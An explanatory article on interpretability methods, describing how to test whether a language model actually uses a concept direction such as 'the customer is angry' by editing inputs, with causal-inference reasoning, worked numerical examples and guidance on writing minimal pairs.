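# Testing concept directions by editing the input instead of the activations

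## Reading a concept direction without being able to change it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, every layer produces one list for each position in the text, often with several thousand entries. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, try to work out what the entries represent.

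One common proposal is that a network encodes a concept as a direction. If an activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, the points move along the concept's direction as the concept becomes more present in the input. Finding such a direction is fairly easy, but showing that the network uses it is harder. The standard test is to alter the activations while the network runs and watch the output. A researcher who can only record activations can instead edit the input to change the concept and as little else as possible, then check whether the activations move along the direction and whether the network's behaviour changes with them.

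Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customer messages. A researcher records the activations of one layer at the last position of each message. She has a direction that supposedly encodes "the customer is angry", and has noticed that the model offers a refund more often when a message's activations lie far along it. She wants to know whether the model offers refunds because of what this direction encodes.

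### Two ways to find a direction

Both of the usual methods start from labelled inputs, here a few hundred messages that human readers have sorted into angry and calm. The simpler method averages the activations of each group and subtracts the calm average from the angry one, which gives an arrow from calm to angry. The other method fits a probe, a simple model that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "angry" when the total is above zero. Logistic regression, a very common choice, picks the weights and constant that make the labels of the training messages as probable as possible. The list of weights is also an arrow in activation space, so it can serve as the concept direction.

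Whichever method she uses, the researcher scales the direction to length 1 and projects each activation onto it. For an activation h and a direction w, the projection is h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …. This gives a single number for each input and position, called the decoded value.

The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-dimensional case that also applies to the anger example. Suppose an activation has only two entries. Angry messages average (1.5, 0) and calm ones (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0), which points along the first entry. Within each group, the first entry has a variance of 1.02, the second has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, so a message whose first entry is high for its group tends to have a low second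 entry.

For data of this shape, the best linear classifier multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a result proportional to (1, 2). The second entry gets twice the weight of the first, although it averages zero in both groups and can't separate them by itself. It helps by cancelling noise. When scatter pushes the first entry up, the second is usually down, so adding the two with these weights removes much of the scatter.

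| Direction | Scaled to length 1 | Gap between group averages | Standard deviation within a group | Messages on the correct side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 1.01 | 93% |
| Best linear probe | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.34 | 0.29 | 99% |

A message with the activation (0.3, −0.6) has a decoded value of 0.3 along the mean difference, which is on the angry side of zero, and about −0.40 along the probe direction, which is on the calm side. The probe is probably right, because the low second entry suggests that scatter has inflated the first.

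Real activations behave similarly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and positive sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how often a random example with the concept gets a higher decoded value than a random example without it. This happened 96–98% of the time for the best probe direction and 60–89% of the time for the mean difference.

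One might want more from a direction than accuracy. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that logistic regression tilts away from the concept's own direction whenever another feature overlaps with it, because the tilt reduces interference from that feature. Mean differences also seem to repeat better across samples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from separate halves of the same data. In one model, on English text, the mean differences from the two halves agreed at 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match) and the probe weights at only 0.52. On Yoruba text neither method gave a repeatable direction, so the researcher should check repeatability on her own data before testing anything else.

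### Decoding and use

Suppose the anger probe classifies 99% of new messages correctly. This shows that we can recover the label from the activations, but not that any later layer does. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, much of it carried over from the words themselves, and a probe uses whatever separates the labels.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines the two claims separately. Information is decodable at a point in the network when a readout can predict the label from the activation there. A component is necessary for a behaviour when removing it reliably damages that behaviour. "Encodes" can also mean something stricter than "decodable". Fabien, a researcher at the AI-auditing organisation SaferAI, required that the part of the activation along the direction carry information only about the concept, and that the rest carry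 no information about it. High probe accuracy is far from enough to show that a direction meets both requirements.

An intervention on activations tests use directly. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation during a run. The researcher would take a calm message, push its activation towards "angry", let the remaining layers finish and see whether the model now offers a refund. Ablation removes the component along the direction, so that angry and calm messages get the same decoded value, and she would then see whether refunds still depend on anger. The message itself stays word for word the same in both cases, so any change in the output must come from the change to the activations. (What the direction means is a separate matter. A push along a swearing direction might produce refunds too.)

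Such tests sometimes contradict the probe, and their results can't be inferred from its score. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, yet ablating the depth direction did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Other interventions suggested that the network's attention step may still use the same information, so the ablation result doesn't establish that the depth signal is useless.

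The probe direction and the mean difference also differ when used for steering. If the later layers in the two-entry example use only the first entry, a push of length 1 along the probe direction moves that entry by 0.45, less than half as far as the same push along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness. When both directions disturbed unrelated text equally, the one that decoded best shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Interventions can fail in other ways, but they at least act on what is being tested.

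### When activations are read-only

With read-only access, a researcher can record activations but cannot change them while the network runs. For example, a company may give her logged activations from its deployed model without the weights or a copy she could run herself. Or a service may accept only text and return activations with each answer. The service is much better for testing by input edits, because she can send as many edited messages as she likes. With a log, she has only the messages customers wrote, unless the company agrees to run new ones for her.

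Brain recordings pose the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applied linear decoders to magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. An experimenter can choose what the participant sees and record what follows, but cannot use the device to set the activity of chosen neurons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) noted that downstream neurons might use the information a decoder recovers from a brain region, but that decoding models do not generally model how the brain processes information.

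Haufe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a surgeon who decides where to cut by looking for large classifier weights. She might remove tissue unrelated to the function and leave the tissue involved in it. In the two-entry example, she would choose the second entry.

### What else could explain the refunds

Refunds rise with the decoded value of the anger direction. We would expect this if the model uses the anger encoded there, but other explanations fit equally well.

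- The direction tracks a correlate of anger, a property that tends to change when anger does, such as swearing or exclamation marks. A delighted customer who writes "Thank you!!!" would then get a high decoded value too.
- The behaviour depends on a correlate. Perhaps angry customers more often report a broken product, and the model offers refunds for broken products whatever the tone of the message.
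- The direction is an unused copy: it carries the customer's anger accurately but has no effect on refunds. The model may still respond to anger, by way of other activations.

More than one of these can be true at once. The unused copy is the hardest to rule out by editing inputs, because removing the anger from a message changes both the copy and whatever the model uses.

A network can plausibly carry a copy of a concept that it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They trained a comparison set on the same number of pairs drawn from the full data, then fitted probes to predict the tense of new sentences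 from each network's internal summary of the sentence. For the simplest type of network, the probe scored 82.2% where tense had been useless in training and 82.4% in the comparison, with chance at 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, tense accuracy for the simplest network fell to about 61%, but it was the same whether or not tense had varied in training. They also built an artificial task on strings of letters and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of them. The "c" had no bearing on the correct answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. These networks predate the current generation of language models, and the probes were small non-linear ones, so the percentages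 do not carry over to other models and probes. Current models probably also encode information they do not need, and if anything larger networks have more room for it, since irrelevant letters in the artificial task became easier to decode as the internal summaries grew.

The most systematic evidence that a direction may track a correlate of a concept comes from images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 148 everyday objects such as horses, cars and buildings. For each object, they fitted an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Then they collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. The second "horse" probe was therefore trained without any images of horses. When tested on images of the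 real objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two directions for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). For comparison, the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. But some of the similarity between the two directions comes from the procedure, because the first probe selected the second probe's training images, which pulled the second direction towards the first.

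A different test in the same paper avoids this difficulty. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, so that probes could no longer use a pasture to identify a horse. The accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of the mean differences from 80% to 54%, both close to guessing. Reliance on the background is the better explanation for most of this drop, because probes fitted with outlines of the objects, so that they had to respond where the object was, fell only from 63% to 59% on the same images. Part of the drop may still reflect how odd an object looks on a random background.

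Still, a small push along the "dog" direction raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an irrelevant direction. These probes seem to have found a mixture of the object and its usual surroundings. An anger direction could easily be a similar mixture of anger and swearing, and the probe's accuracy on ordinary customer messages would not show how much of each it contained, because the two mostly occur together in those messages.

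## What follows when the decoded value and the behaviour change together

Suppose the researcher rewrites a calm complaint, "My kettle stopped working after two days. What can you do?", as "My damn kettle died after two days. This is a disgrace. What are you going to do about it?" She sends each version to the model many times. The decoded value rises from −1.2 to 0.8, and the share of replies that offer a refund rises from 20% to 55%. This is a joint shift, because the same edit changed both the decoded value and the behaviour.

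The result is consistent with the model using the anger direction, but at least three causal structures would produce the same result. An arrow here means "affects".

- Edit → decoded value → refund. The rewrite moves the activation along the direction, and later layers offer more refunds because of that movement.
- Edit → decoded value and, separately, edit → refund. The model responds to anger, but through other activations. The direction is an unused copy.
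- Edit → swearing → decoded value and refund. The rewrite added "damn". Swearing raises the decoded value and also brings refunds, and the customer's anger plays no part.

A real network may combine them.

### What randomising the edit settles

In ordinary customer messages, anger may appear alongside other grounds for a refund, such as a broken product. An experimenter can break such links by assigning treatments at random. *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of neurofeedback, in which depressed patients learn to produce particular patterns of brain activity. If patients choose between the real training and a placebo, younger patients may prefer the real one, and age may also affect mood. Assigning patients by coin toss removes the influence of age on who gets the training, so a difference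 in mood between two large groups must come from the training.

The researcher could toss a coin to decide which version of each complaint to send. If she can query the model freely, sending both versions is better because each complaint then serves as its own comparison.

Either way, she randomises the whole edit, not just the anger. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, describe a similar ambiguity in an old dispute over whether a high-cholesterol diet helps or harms the heart. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. "Make the message angrier" is just as ambiguous, since a writer can do it with insults, capital letters or cold formality.

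In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which causal conclusions such experiments support. They consider a stimulus, several recorded features of brain activity and a response. In the anger test, the stimulus is the choice between the calm and the angry version, the decoded value is one of the features, and the refund is the response.

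Under their rule for the stimulus, a feature that varies with a randomised stimulus is an effect of it. Without randomisation, the two could also vary together because the feature affects the stimulus or because something else affects both. Their rule for the response is weaker. A feature that varies with the response is only a potential cause of it. The response comes later, so it can't have affected the feature, but something else may have affected both, because the response can't be randomised.

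So the researcher can conclude that her edit raised both the decoded value and refunds. The weaker rule applies to whether the decoded value raised refunds, because that is a question about the response.

Weichwald and colleagues support the weaker rule with small counterexamples, which are easy to adapt to refunds. Let X₁ and X₂ be two recorded features and R the refund.

In X₂ ← X₁ → R, the model uses X₁, and X₂ is an unused copy of it. Both vary with refunds, but only X₁ causes them.

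A model fitted to predict refunds from all the recorded features at once can rely on features that don't cause refunds. Suppose refunds (R) depend on H, an activation that marks a broken product and that the researcher hasn't recorded. X₁ is the sum of H and X₂, and X₂ reflects the length of the message, so the causal graph is X₂ → X₁ ← H → R. Then X₁ − X₂ equals H and predicts refunds perfectly. The prediction needs both recorded features, but changing either one would not affect refunds.

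Researchers who rank features by their contribution to a prediction can also discard a cause. In X₂ → X₁ → R, X₂ affects refunds only through X₁, so it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses X₁.

Predicting the stimulus S can mislead in a similar way, because a variable can help predict S without being affected by it. In S → X₁ ← X₂, for example, X₂ helps because it explains some of the variation in X₁. The second entry in Haufe and colleagues' example helps the probe in the same way.

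A feature that doesn't vary with the response isn't a cause of it, unless two of the feature's effects cancel exactly. Weichwald and colleagues learned more by combining the two kinds of analysis on recordings from 17 people who had to either rest or plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of one brain rhythm at six sources. All six varied with the instruction, so the instruction affected all six. Only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, still helped to predict the instruction once the other five were known, which means that the instruction reached the remaining four indirectly. This inference treats a failure to find a link as evidence that there is none. The analysis gives some idea of how the instruction spread through the brain, but not of which source, if any, governs the movement.

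More randomisation of the same kind would not help. Weichwald and Peters imagine an experiment in which alcohol slows activity in several brain regions, and two of them remain correlated after the experimenter accounts for everything else she measured. The first region may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or an unmeasured region may drive both. All three would produce the same results at every dose of alcohol. She would have to act on one of the regions to tell them apart.

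*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the same problem in language models. Activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a model refuses a request, while another concept encoded at an earlier layer affects both the activations and the refusal. The paper distinguishes evidence that two things vary together from evidence that changing one changes the other. When an input edit changes both the decoded value and the behaviour, it shows that the input affects the behaviour, but only that the value along the direction varies with it.

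### Four possible outcomes

A single edit has four possible outcomes. The table assumes that human readers agree the edit changed the anger in the message.

| Decoded value | Refunds | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change | The edit affects both | All three causal structures |
| Changes | Stay the same | The direction has no effect on refunds here | A correlate may have cancelled the effect, or refunds may have had no room to move |
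| Stays the same | Change | The edit reached refunds by a route other than this decoded value | The direction may matter for other edits |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | Neither responds to this edit | Whether either responds to other signs of anger |

All three structures would produce a joint shift, so observing the shift does little to favour any of them. It does rule out some less interesting possibilities, such as a direction whose decoded value does not respond to the edit at all.

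The third row is more informative. Suppose the decoded value stays at −1.2 while refunds rise from 20% to 55%. The first structure can't produce this, because in it the edit affects refunds only by moving the decoded value. One clear case like this is enough to refute that explanation for that edit, whereas even a hundred cases in which both change together would not establish it.

The refutation applies only to the decoded value at the layer and position she recorded, though. The model might use the same direction at another position, or use it for insults but not for sarcasm. She should also check that her rewrite didn't give the model a new reason to refund, for instance by dropping the detail that the kettle was two days old.

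She can use the same reasoning when the decoded value changes. If two rewrites of one complaint both raise it by 2, but the first raises refunds to 55% while the second leaves them at 25%, the edits don't affect refunds only through the decoded value. Weichwald and Peters generalise this check. If a model contains all the causes of an outcome, the relationship between those causes and the outcome should stay the same across people, sessions and experiments, provided the changes between them don't affect the outcome directly. A relationship that fails to carry over involves the wrong variables or leaves out an important one. A relationship that does carry over may still not be causal, and Weichwald and Peters give an example of a non-causal model that passes the check.

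The second row counts against the direction, but the model may already refund nearly everyone, in which case a further push could barely raise the refund rate. Or the edit may have changed two things whose effects on refunds cancel.

### Telling the concept from a correlate with a second edit

A simple equation makes both the cancellation and the remedy easier to see. Suppose the effects of anger and swearing on refunds add up:

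behaviour change = b_c × concept change + b_f × correlate change

Here b_c is the effect of one unit of anger and b_f is the effect of one unit of swearing. Effects measured in percentage points don't add well near 0% and 100%, so the researcher can measure behaviour in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a refund divided by the probability of no refund. An increase from 20% to 55% is a change of about 1.6 in log odds.

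If readers rate the kettle rewrite as 1 unit angrier and it also adds 0.8 units of swearing, the equation becomes 1.6 = b_c + 0.8 × b_f. Then b_c is 1.6 if swearing has no effect, and b_f is 2 if anger has no effect. Any other pair on the same line fits equally well, such as b_c = 0.8 and b_f = 1.

The next table gives the behaviour change that the two extreme explanations predict for other edits.

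| Edit | Anger change | Swearing change | If only anger matters | If only swearing matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original rewrite | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A rewrite half as strong | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Angry, no swearing | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Angry, a little swearing | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Swearing without anger | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

The weaker rewrite doesn't help separate the explanations, and neither would any number of similar rewrites, because anger and swearing change in the same proportion as before. The edit that changes only anger separates the explanations completely. If it moves behaviour by 0.8, both anger and swearing affect behaviour, with b_c = 0.8 and b_f = 1.

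In principle, the second edit can be impure, as long as it changes anger and swearing in a different proportion from the first. But if the proportions are similar, small measurement errors cause large errors in b_c and b_f. If the second edit changes anger by 1 and swearing by 0.7, an error of 0.1 in its measured effect on behaviour shifts b_f by 1 and b_c by 0.8. With the pure edit, the same error shifts b_f by 0.125 and b_c by 0.1.

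The effects of a rewrite can cancel if they have opposite signs. Suppose anger raises refunds by 1 per unit and swearing lowers them by 1.25. The original rewrite, which adds 1 unit of anger and 0.8 units of swearing, then changes refunds by 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0. The researcher would see the decoded value change while the refund rate stayed the same, and might wrongly conclude that anger is irrelevant.

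With one concept and k correlates, there are k + 1 unknown effects. To estimate them all, she needs k + 1 edits, and no edit's changes can be a weighted sum of the others'. She can sometimes find b_c alone with fewer. Suppose one rewrite changes anger by 1 and exclamation marks by 0.5 but leaves swearing unchanged, and another edit adds only 1 unit of exclamation marks. Subtracting half of the second edit's effect from the first's gives the effect of anger, even though neither edit changed anger on its own. Measurement error requires additional edits. So does any interaction, such as swearing that matters only when the customer is angry, because it adds another unknown.

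The count includes only the correlates she has thought of. If politeness falls in every edit that raises anger and she hasn't listed it, b_c includes its effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that if a method learns concepts from pairs of examples in which sentiment and topic always change together, what it recovers will not correspond to either one separately.

The decoded value needs a separate equation with different effects, which can be estimated from the same edits. For example, the decoded value may respond mainly to swearing, while refunds respond mainly to anger. If an edit changes only anger and both the decoded value and refunds change, then anger affects both, which rules out the third causal structure. The second is still possible, because the model may get the information about anger from activations unrelated to the direction.

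### The edit as an instrumental variable

Economists have long used instrumental variables to study causes they can't set directly. An instrumental variable shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* applies the idea to neurons. In the equation Y = βX + U, X and Y are the activities of two neurons, β is the effect of X on Y, and U is everything else in the brain that influences Y. Because much of U also influences X, comparing X with Y gives the wrong β. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes the simplest case, in which β is zero but X and Y rise and fall together because an unobserved third neuron sends input to both. An instrument that shifts only X would show that Y doesn't change in response.

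For the anger test, the instrument is the edit. The kettle rewrite raised the decoded value by 2 and the log odds of a refund by 1.6, which suggests that each unit of decoded value adds 0.8. This calculation is valid under three conditions:

1. Nothing that affects both the decoded value and refunds also influences which version she sends. Randomising takes care of this.
2. The edit changes the decoded value. She can check this in her recordings.
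3. The edit affects refunds only through the decoded value.

The third condition, usually called the exclusion condition, is very hard to satisfy in a neural network. Editing the words changes thousands of activations across many positions, while the decoded value summarises the activations at one position with a single number. If the direction holds a copy of the information that the network doesn't use, the calculation still gives 0.8, even though the true effect is zero.

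Survey experiments have a similar problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, note that describing an imaginary country as "a democracy" also changes where respondents think the country is. Changing one word can therefore affect the answer in several ways. A language model may likewise respond to an angry message as though the fault in the product were more serious.

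Averaging over many messages creates a further difficulty. Vilfort and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, study experiments in which randomly assigned information changes people's beliefs, and the beliefs change what they do. Besides exclusion, they require a monotonicity condition, which in its usual form means that the information never moves different people's beliefs in opposite directions. They found that two common ways of calculating the effect can give some people a negative weight in the average.

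Dividing the total change in behaviour by the total change in decoded value can give an effect with the wrong sign if edits raise the decoded value for some messages and lower it for others. Suppose an "angrier" rewrite lowers one message's decoded value by 2, and each unit changes behaviour by 0.5, so behaviour changes by −1. For another message, the rewrite raises the decoded value by 1, and each unit changes behaviour by 2, so behaviour changes by +2. The total change is +1 in behaviour and −1 in decoded value, which gives an effect of −1 per unit even though the effect is positive for both messages. The researcher should check the decoded values of individual pairs before averaging.

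### A test that an unused copy passes

The exclusion condition is usually defended by argument, but Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders*, found a way to test it. For a randomised stimulus s and two later measurements, x and y, they prove that x is a cause of y if s and x are related, s and y are related, and s carries no further information about y once x is known.

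The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never by numerical coincidence. Since s is randomised, the first two findings mean that s affects both x and y. If s affected y by any route that avoided x, s would still help to predict y after we knew x. It doesn't, so s affects y only through x, which means that x affects y.

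Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts y from x and check whether the prediction errors are unrelated to s and x. In simulated brain signals with at least 30 trials per condition, the method wrongly reported a cause less than 2% of the time, unless they set a very lax threshold for accepting independence. They also tried it on three people who had learned to raise or lower a fast rhythm in one region of the parietal cortex on instruction. Of 15,028 locations elsewhere in the cortex, 4,674 passed the test for being influenced by that region, and nine passed the reverse test for influencing it. The main area they identified agreed with earlier brain-stimulation work, which is encouraging, though they didn't stimulate anything themselves.

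They suggest using the test for behaviour too, with a weighted sum of brain measurements as x. A decoded value is the same kind of weighted sum, so the test seems well suited to the anger direction. It would also catch many false leads. Suppose a calm message and an angry one both have a decoded value of 0.5, but the model refunds the angry customer 50% of the time and the calm one 30%. If such differences persist across many messages, knowing whether a message is the calm or the angry version helps predict refunds even when we already know the decoded value, and the test is inconclusive.

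An exact copy of a cause can pass the test even if the model never uses the copy. Suppose, for simplicity, that refunds depend only on a quantity u that later layers read, and that the decoded value always equals 3u but no later layer reads it. The decoded value and refunds both vary with the version of the message. Two messages with the same decoded value have the same u, so they have the same chance of a refund, whatever their versions. All three conditions hold, so the decoded value passes the test as a cause, even though overwriting it during a run would not affect refunds.

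The theorem still holds, because this case violates its faithfulness assumption. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues make the same point about perfectly correlated brain signals, which trivially satisfy the third condition. They consider such violations unlikely a priori, since exact coincidences are a vanishingly small share of the possible cases. That seems reasonable for a brain, where a copy would pick up its own noise. If a calm and an angry message happened to give the same copied value, the quantity actually used would still tend to be higher for the angry one. The version would therefore remain informative, and the copy would fail the test.

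A trained network usually computes its activations without noise. Language models often choose their words at random, but they do so after the network has processed the message, so the randomness scatters the replies but not the copy. Exact copies also arise easily, because in most language models each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received, and whatever later layers don't overwrite passes forward unchanged. If layer 12 uses the anger value and no later layer uses or changes it, the value recorded at layer 20 is an exact copy that has no further effect. Researchers who can intervene on activations have found decodable information that has no influence, for instance in the last layer of the image networks in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) and among the probe features in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

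Determinism causes another problem for the test. Two different messages rarely have exactly the same decoded value, so the value identifies the message if it is read to enough decimal places. Knowing the version then adds no information, and the third condition holds for almost any direction, including one chosen at random. The test is informative only if the researcher restricts how refunds may depend on the decoded value, as Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues do by using a straight line.

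No analysis of input edits can show whether a network uses a value u or an exact copy of it. Suppose two networks both compute the same u and a copy equal to 3u from every message. Later layers use u in the first network and the copy divided by 3 in the second. For any message, the two networks have the same activations up to those layers and give the same replies, so no calculation based on recordings can tell them apart. An intervention on the activations can, because it sets the copy to a value that doesn't match u, which no message can do.

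In Weichwald and Peters's terms, the two networks are equivalent under interventions on the input but not under interventions on the activations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. More generally, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine the effects of interventions.

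With access to the activations, we could determine whether this copy matters, but we couldn't answer every question about how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the network, even under strict causal criteria.

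If a direction only approximately copies the quantity the network uses, some input will make the two differ. Suppose the anger direction follows that quantity closely for insults and complaints but misses sarcasm. On ordinary rewrites, the decoded value and the behaviour would keep changing together. But if the researcher rewrote the kettle complaint as "Two whole days of tea, what a triumph of engineering", the decoded value might stay at −1.2 while refunds rose.

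## Writing input pairs that differ in one concept

The first kettle rewrite added swearing along with the anger, and the sarcastic one dropped the customer's question. To attribute a change to anger, the researcher needs minimal pairs, which are messages meant to differ only in the concept under test. She can produce them in five steps: define the concept, list its correlates, choose a kind of edit, write the pairs and audit them.

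### Defining the concept and listing its correlates

"The customer is angry" could mean that the customer says so, that the wording shows it, or that anyone would be angry after what happened. It could also mean anger at the company or at a courier. The researcher needs a definition that lets two readers mostly agree about the same message, such as "the wording shows that the writer is angry with the company". Under this definition, a customer who has waited six weeks and writes a friendly reminder doesn't count as angry, even if he feels angry.

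She then needs two lists of correlates. The first contains features other than anger that might raise the decoded value, such as swearing, capital letters, exclamation marks and length. She can find candidates by reading the calm messages with the highest decoded values. The second contains features other than anger that might lead to a refund, such as a serious fault, an explicit demand for money or a threat to leave. For these, she can read the calm messages that led to refunds.

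### Total or direct effect

Before editing an input, a researcher has to decide how to handle the concept's consequences, such as the effect of gender on occupation. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, describes a hypothetical language model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, it answers yes more often if the person is a man.

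Suppose we edit a man's biography to describe a woman. Gender influences which occupations people enter, so we could change the occupation too. We would then measure the total effect of gender, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines as the effect along all causal paths from cause to outcome. If we keep the occupation the same, we measure the direct effect. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern.

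| Occupation | Share of men | Share of women | Probability of "yes" for a man | Probability of "yes" for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid | 40% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Low-paid | 20% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average probability is 0.66 for men and 0.38 for women, so the total effect of changing a man to a woman is −0.28. If we change the gender in the men's biographies but keep their occupations the same, the average falls to 0.54, so the direct effect is −0.12. The remaining −0.16 comes through occupation.

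The direct effect also depends on the occupation. It is zero for lawyers and −0.3 for accountants, so a researcher who wrote pairs only about lawyers would conclude that gender has no direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which uses gender and hiring as an example, warns that in nonlinear systems the effect can change with the values at which we hold the other variables.

Measuring a total effect requires an assumption about what causes what in the world. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) write this assumption down as a causal model of the concepts. They use it to work out how the other concepts respond to a change in one, then translate the result into an input for the network. A different causal model could lead to a different explanation of the same network. For images, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation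 with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines both an edit that keeps the other attributes at their observed values and one that lets them respond to the change.

(The same terms also describe paths inside a network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) divides the effect of a gender edit into the part that passes through a chosen neuron and the part that doesn't. This requires setting the neuron's value, which read-only access rules out.)

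Angry customers are more likely to demand their money back. If a company wants to know how angry customers fare, the angry version of a message should include that demand. A researcher testing the anger direction should instead measure the direct effect of anger, so she keeps the product, the fault and the request the same in both versions. Otherwise, the model may be responding to the demand. She can't hold everything else fixed, because anger has to show somewhere in the wording and some concepts are tied to their correlates by definition.

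### Four kinds of edit

| Kind of edit | What it holds fixed | What it tends to change by accident | How natural the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word swap | All other words and their order | How common or formal the word is, and how well it fits the rest | Good if the word fits, otherwise odd |
| Template with one changing quantity | Everything except the quantity | Whatever else the quantity implies | Each message is plausible, but the set is repetitive |
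| Human rewrite | What the writer was told to keep and noticed | Length, detail and the writer's favourite phrases | Usually the best |
| Rewrite by a language model | What the prompt lists, if the model complies | Tone, emphasis and sometimes facts | Fluent, but often recognisable in style |

A program can check most aspects of a single-word swap. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a check in which a language model accepts an edit only if replacing one value in the original text reproduces the edited text. The check also limits the change in length and rejects additions, such as replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends". It doesn't detect whether the new word brings in a second concept, as when changing "disappointed" to "livid" also introduces a rarer word.

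A template can produce a graded series by varying one number, such as the wait in "I have been on hold for 5 minutes" (then 20, then 60) or the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking. If the decoded value rises with the waiting time, the number must be responsible, because nothing else changed. But the model may offer refunds to compensate for long waits, regardless of the customer's mood. The waiting-time series also doesn't meet the definition above, because its wording shows no anger.

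Human rewrites became a standard tool in language research around 2020. That year, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published a set of film reviews that they had paid people to revise, flipping the verdict without making unnecessary changes. They called this counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones. The same year, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, for which experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. Models scored lower on the edited examples. For later collections, such as the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, people were asked to edit one aspect of a text at a time.

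Language models now write many of these pairs because they can produce hundreds very cheaply. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) has a useful prompt that lists the concepts in a text, marks each one as "keep" or "change", and asks for only the requested edit. The model must then comment on whether the result contradicts itself and answer yes or no to whether it is coherent.

Evidence on the quality of such edits is mixed. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited the reasoning of scientific papers, and human annotators judged 88% of the edits correct and 91.3% plausible. Splitting the task into stages, with a separate request to the model for each, substantially improved the edits. About one in eight was still judged incorrect, so edits made this way need to be checked before use.

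Some rewrites change too little. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that models often made incomplete or superficial edits, such as adding "not" where the text needed deeper changes. Others change far more than necessary. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), models had to rewrite an input so that their own answer would change. On one data set, three models succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases, but their normalised edit distance, a measure of how much text changed, ranged from 14 to 61.

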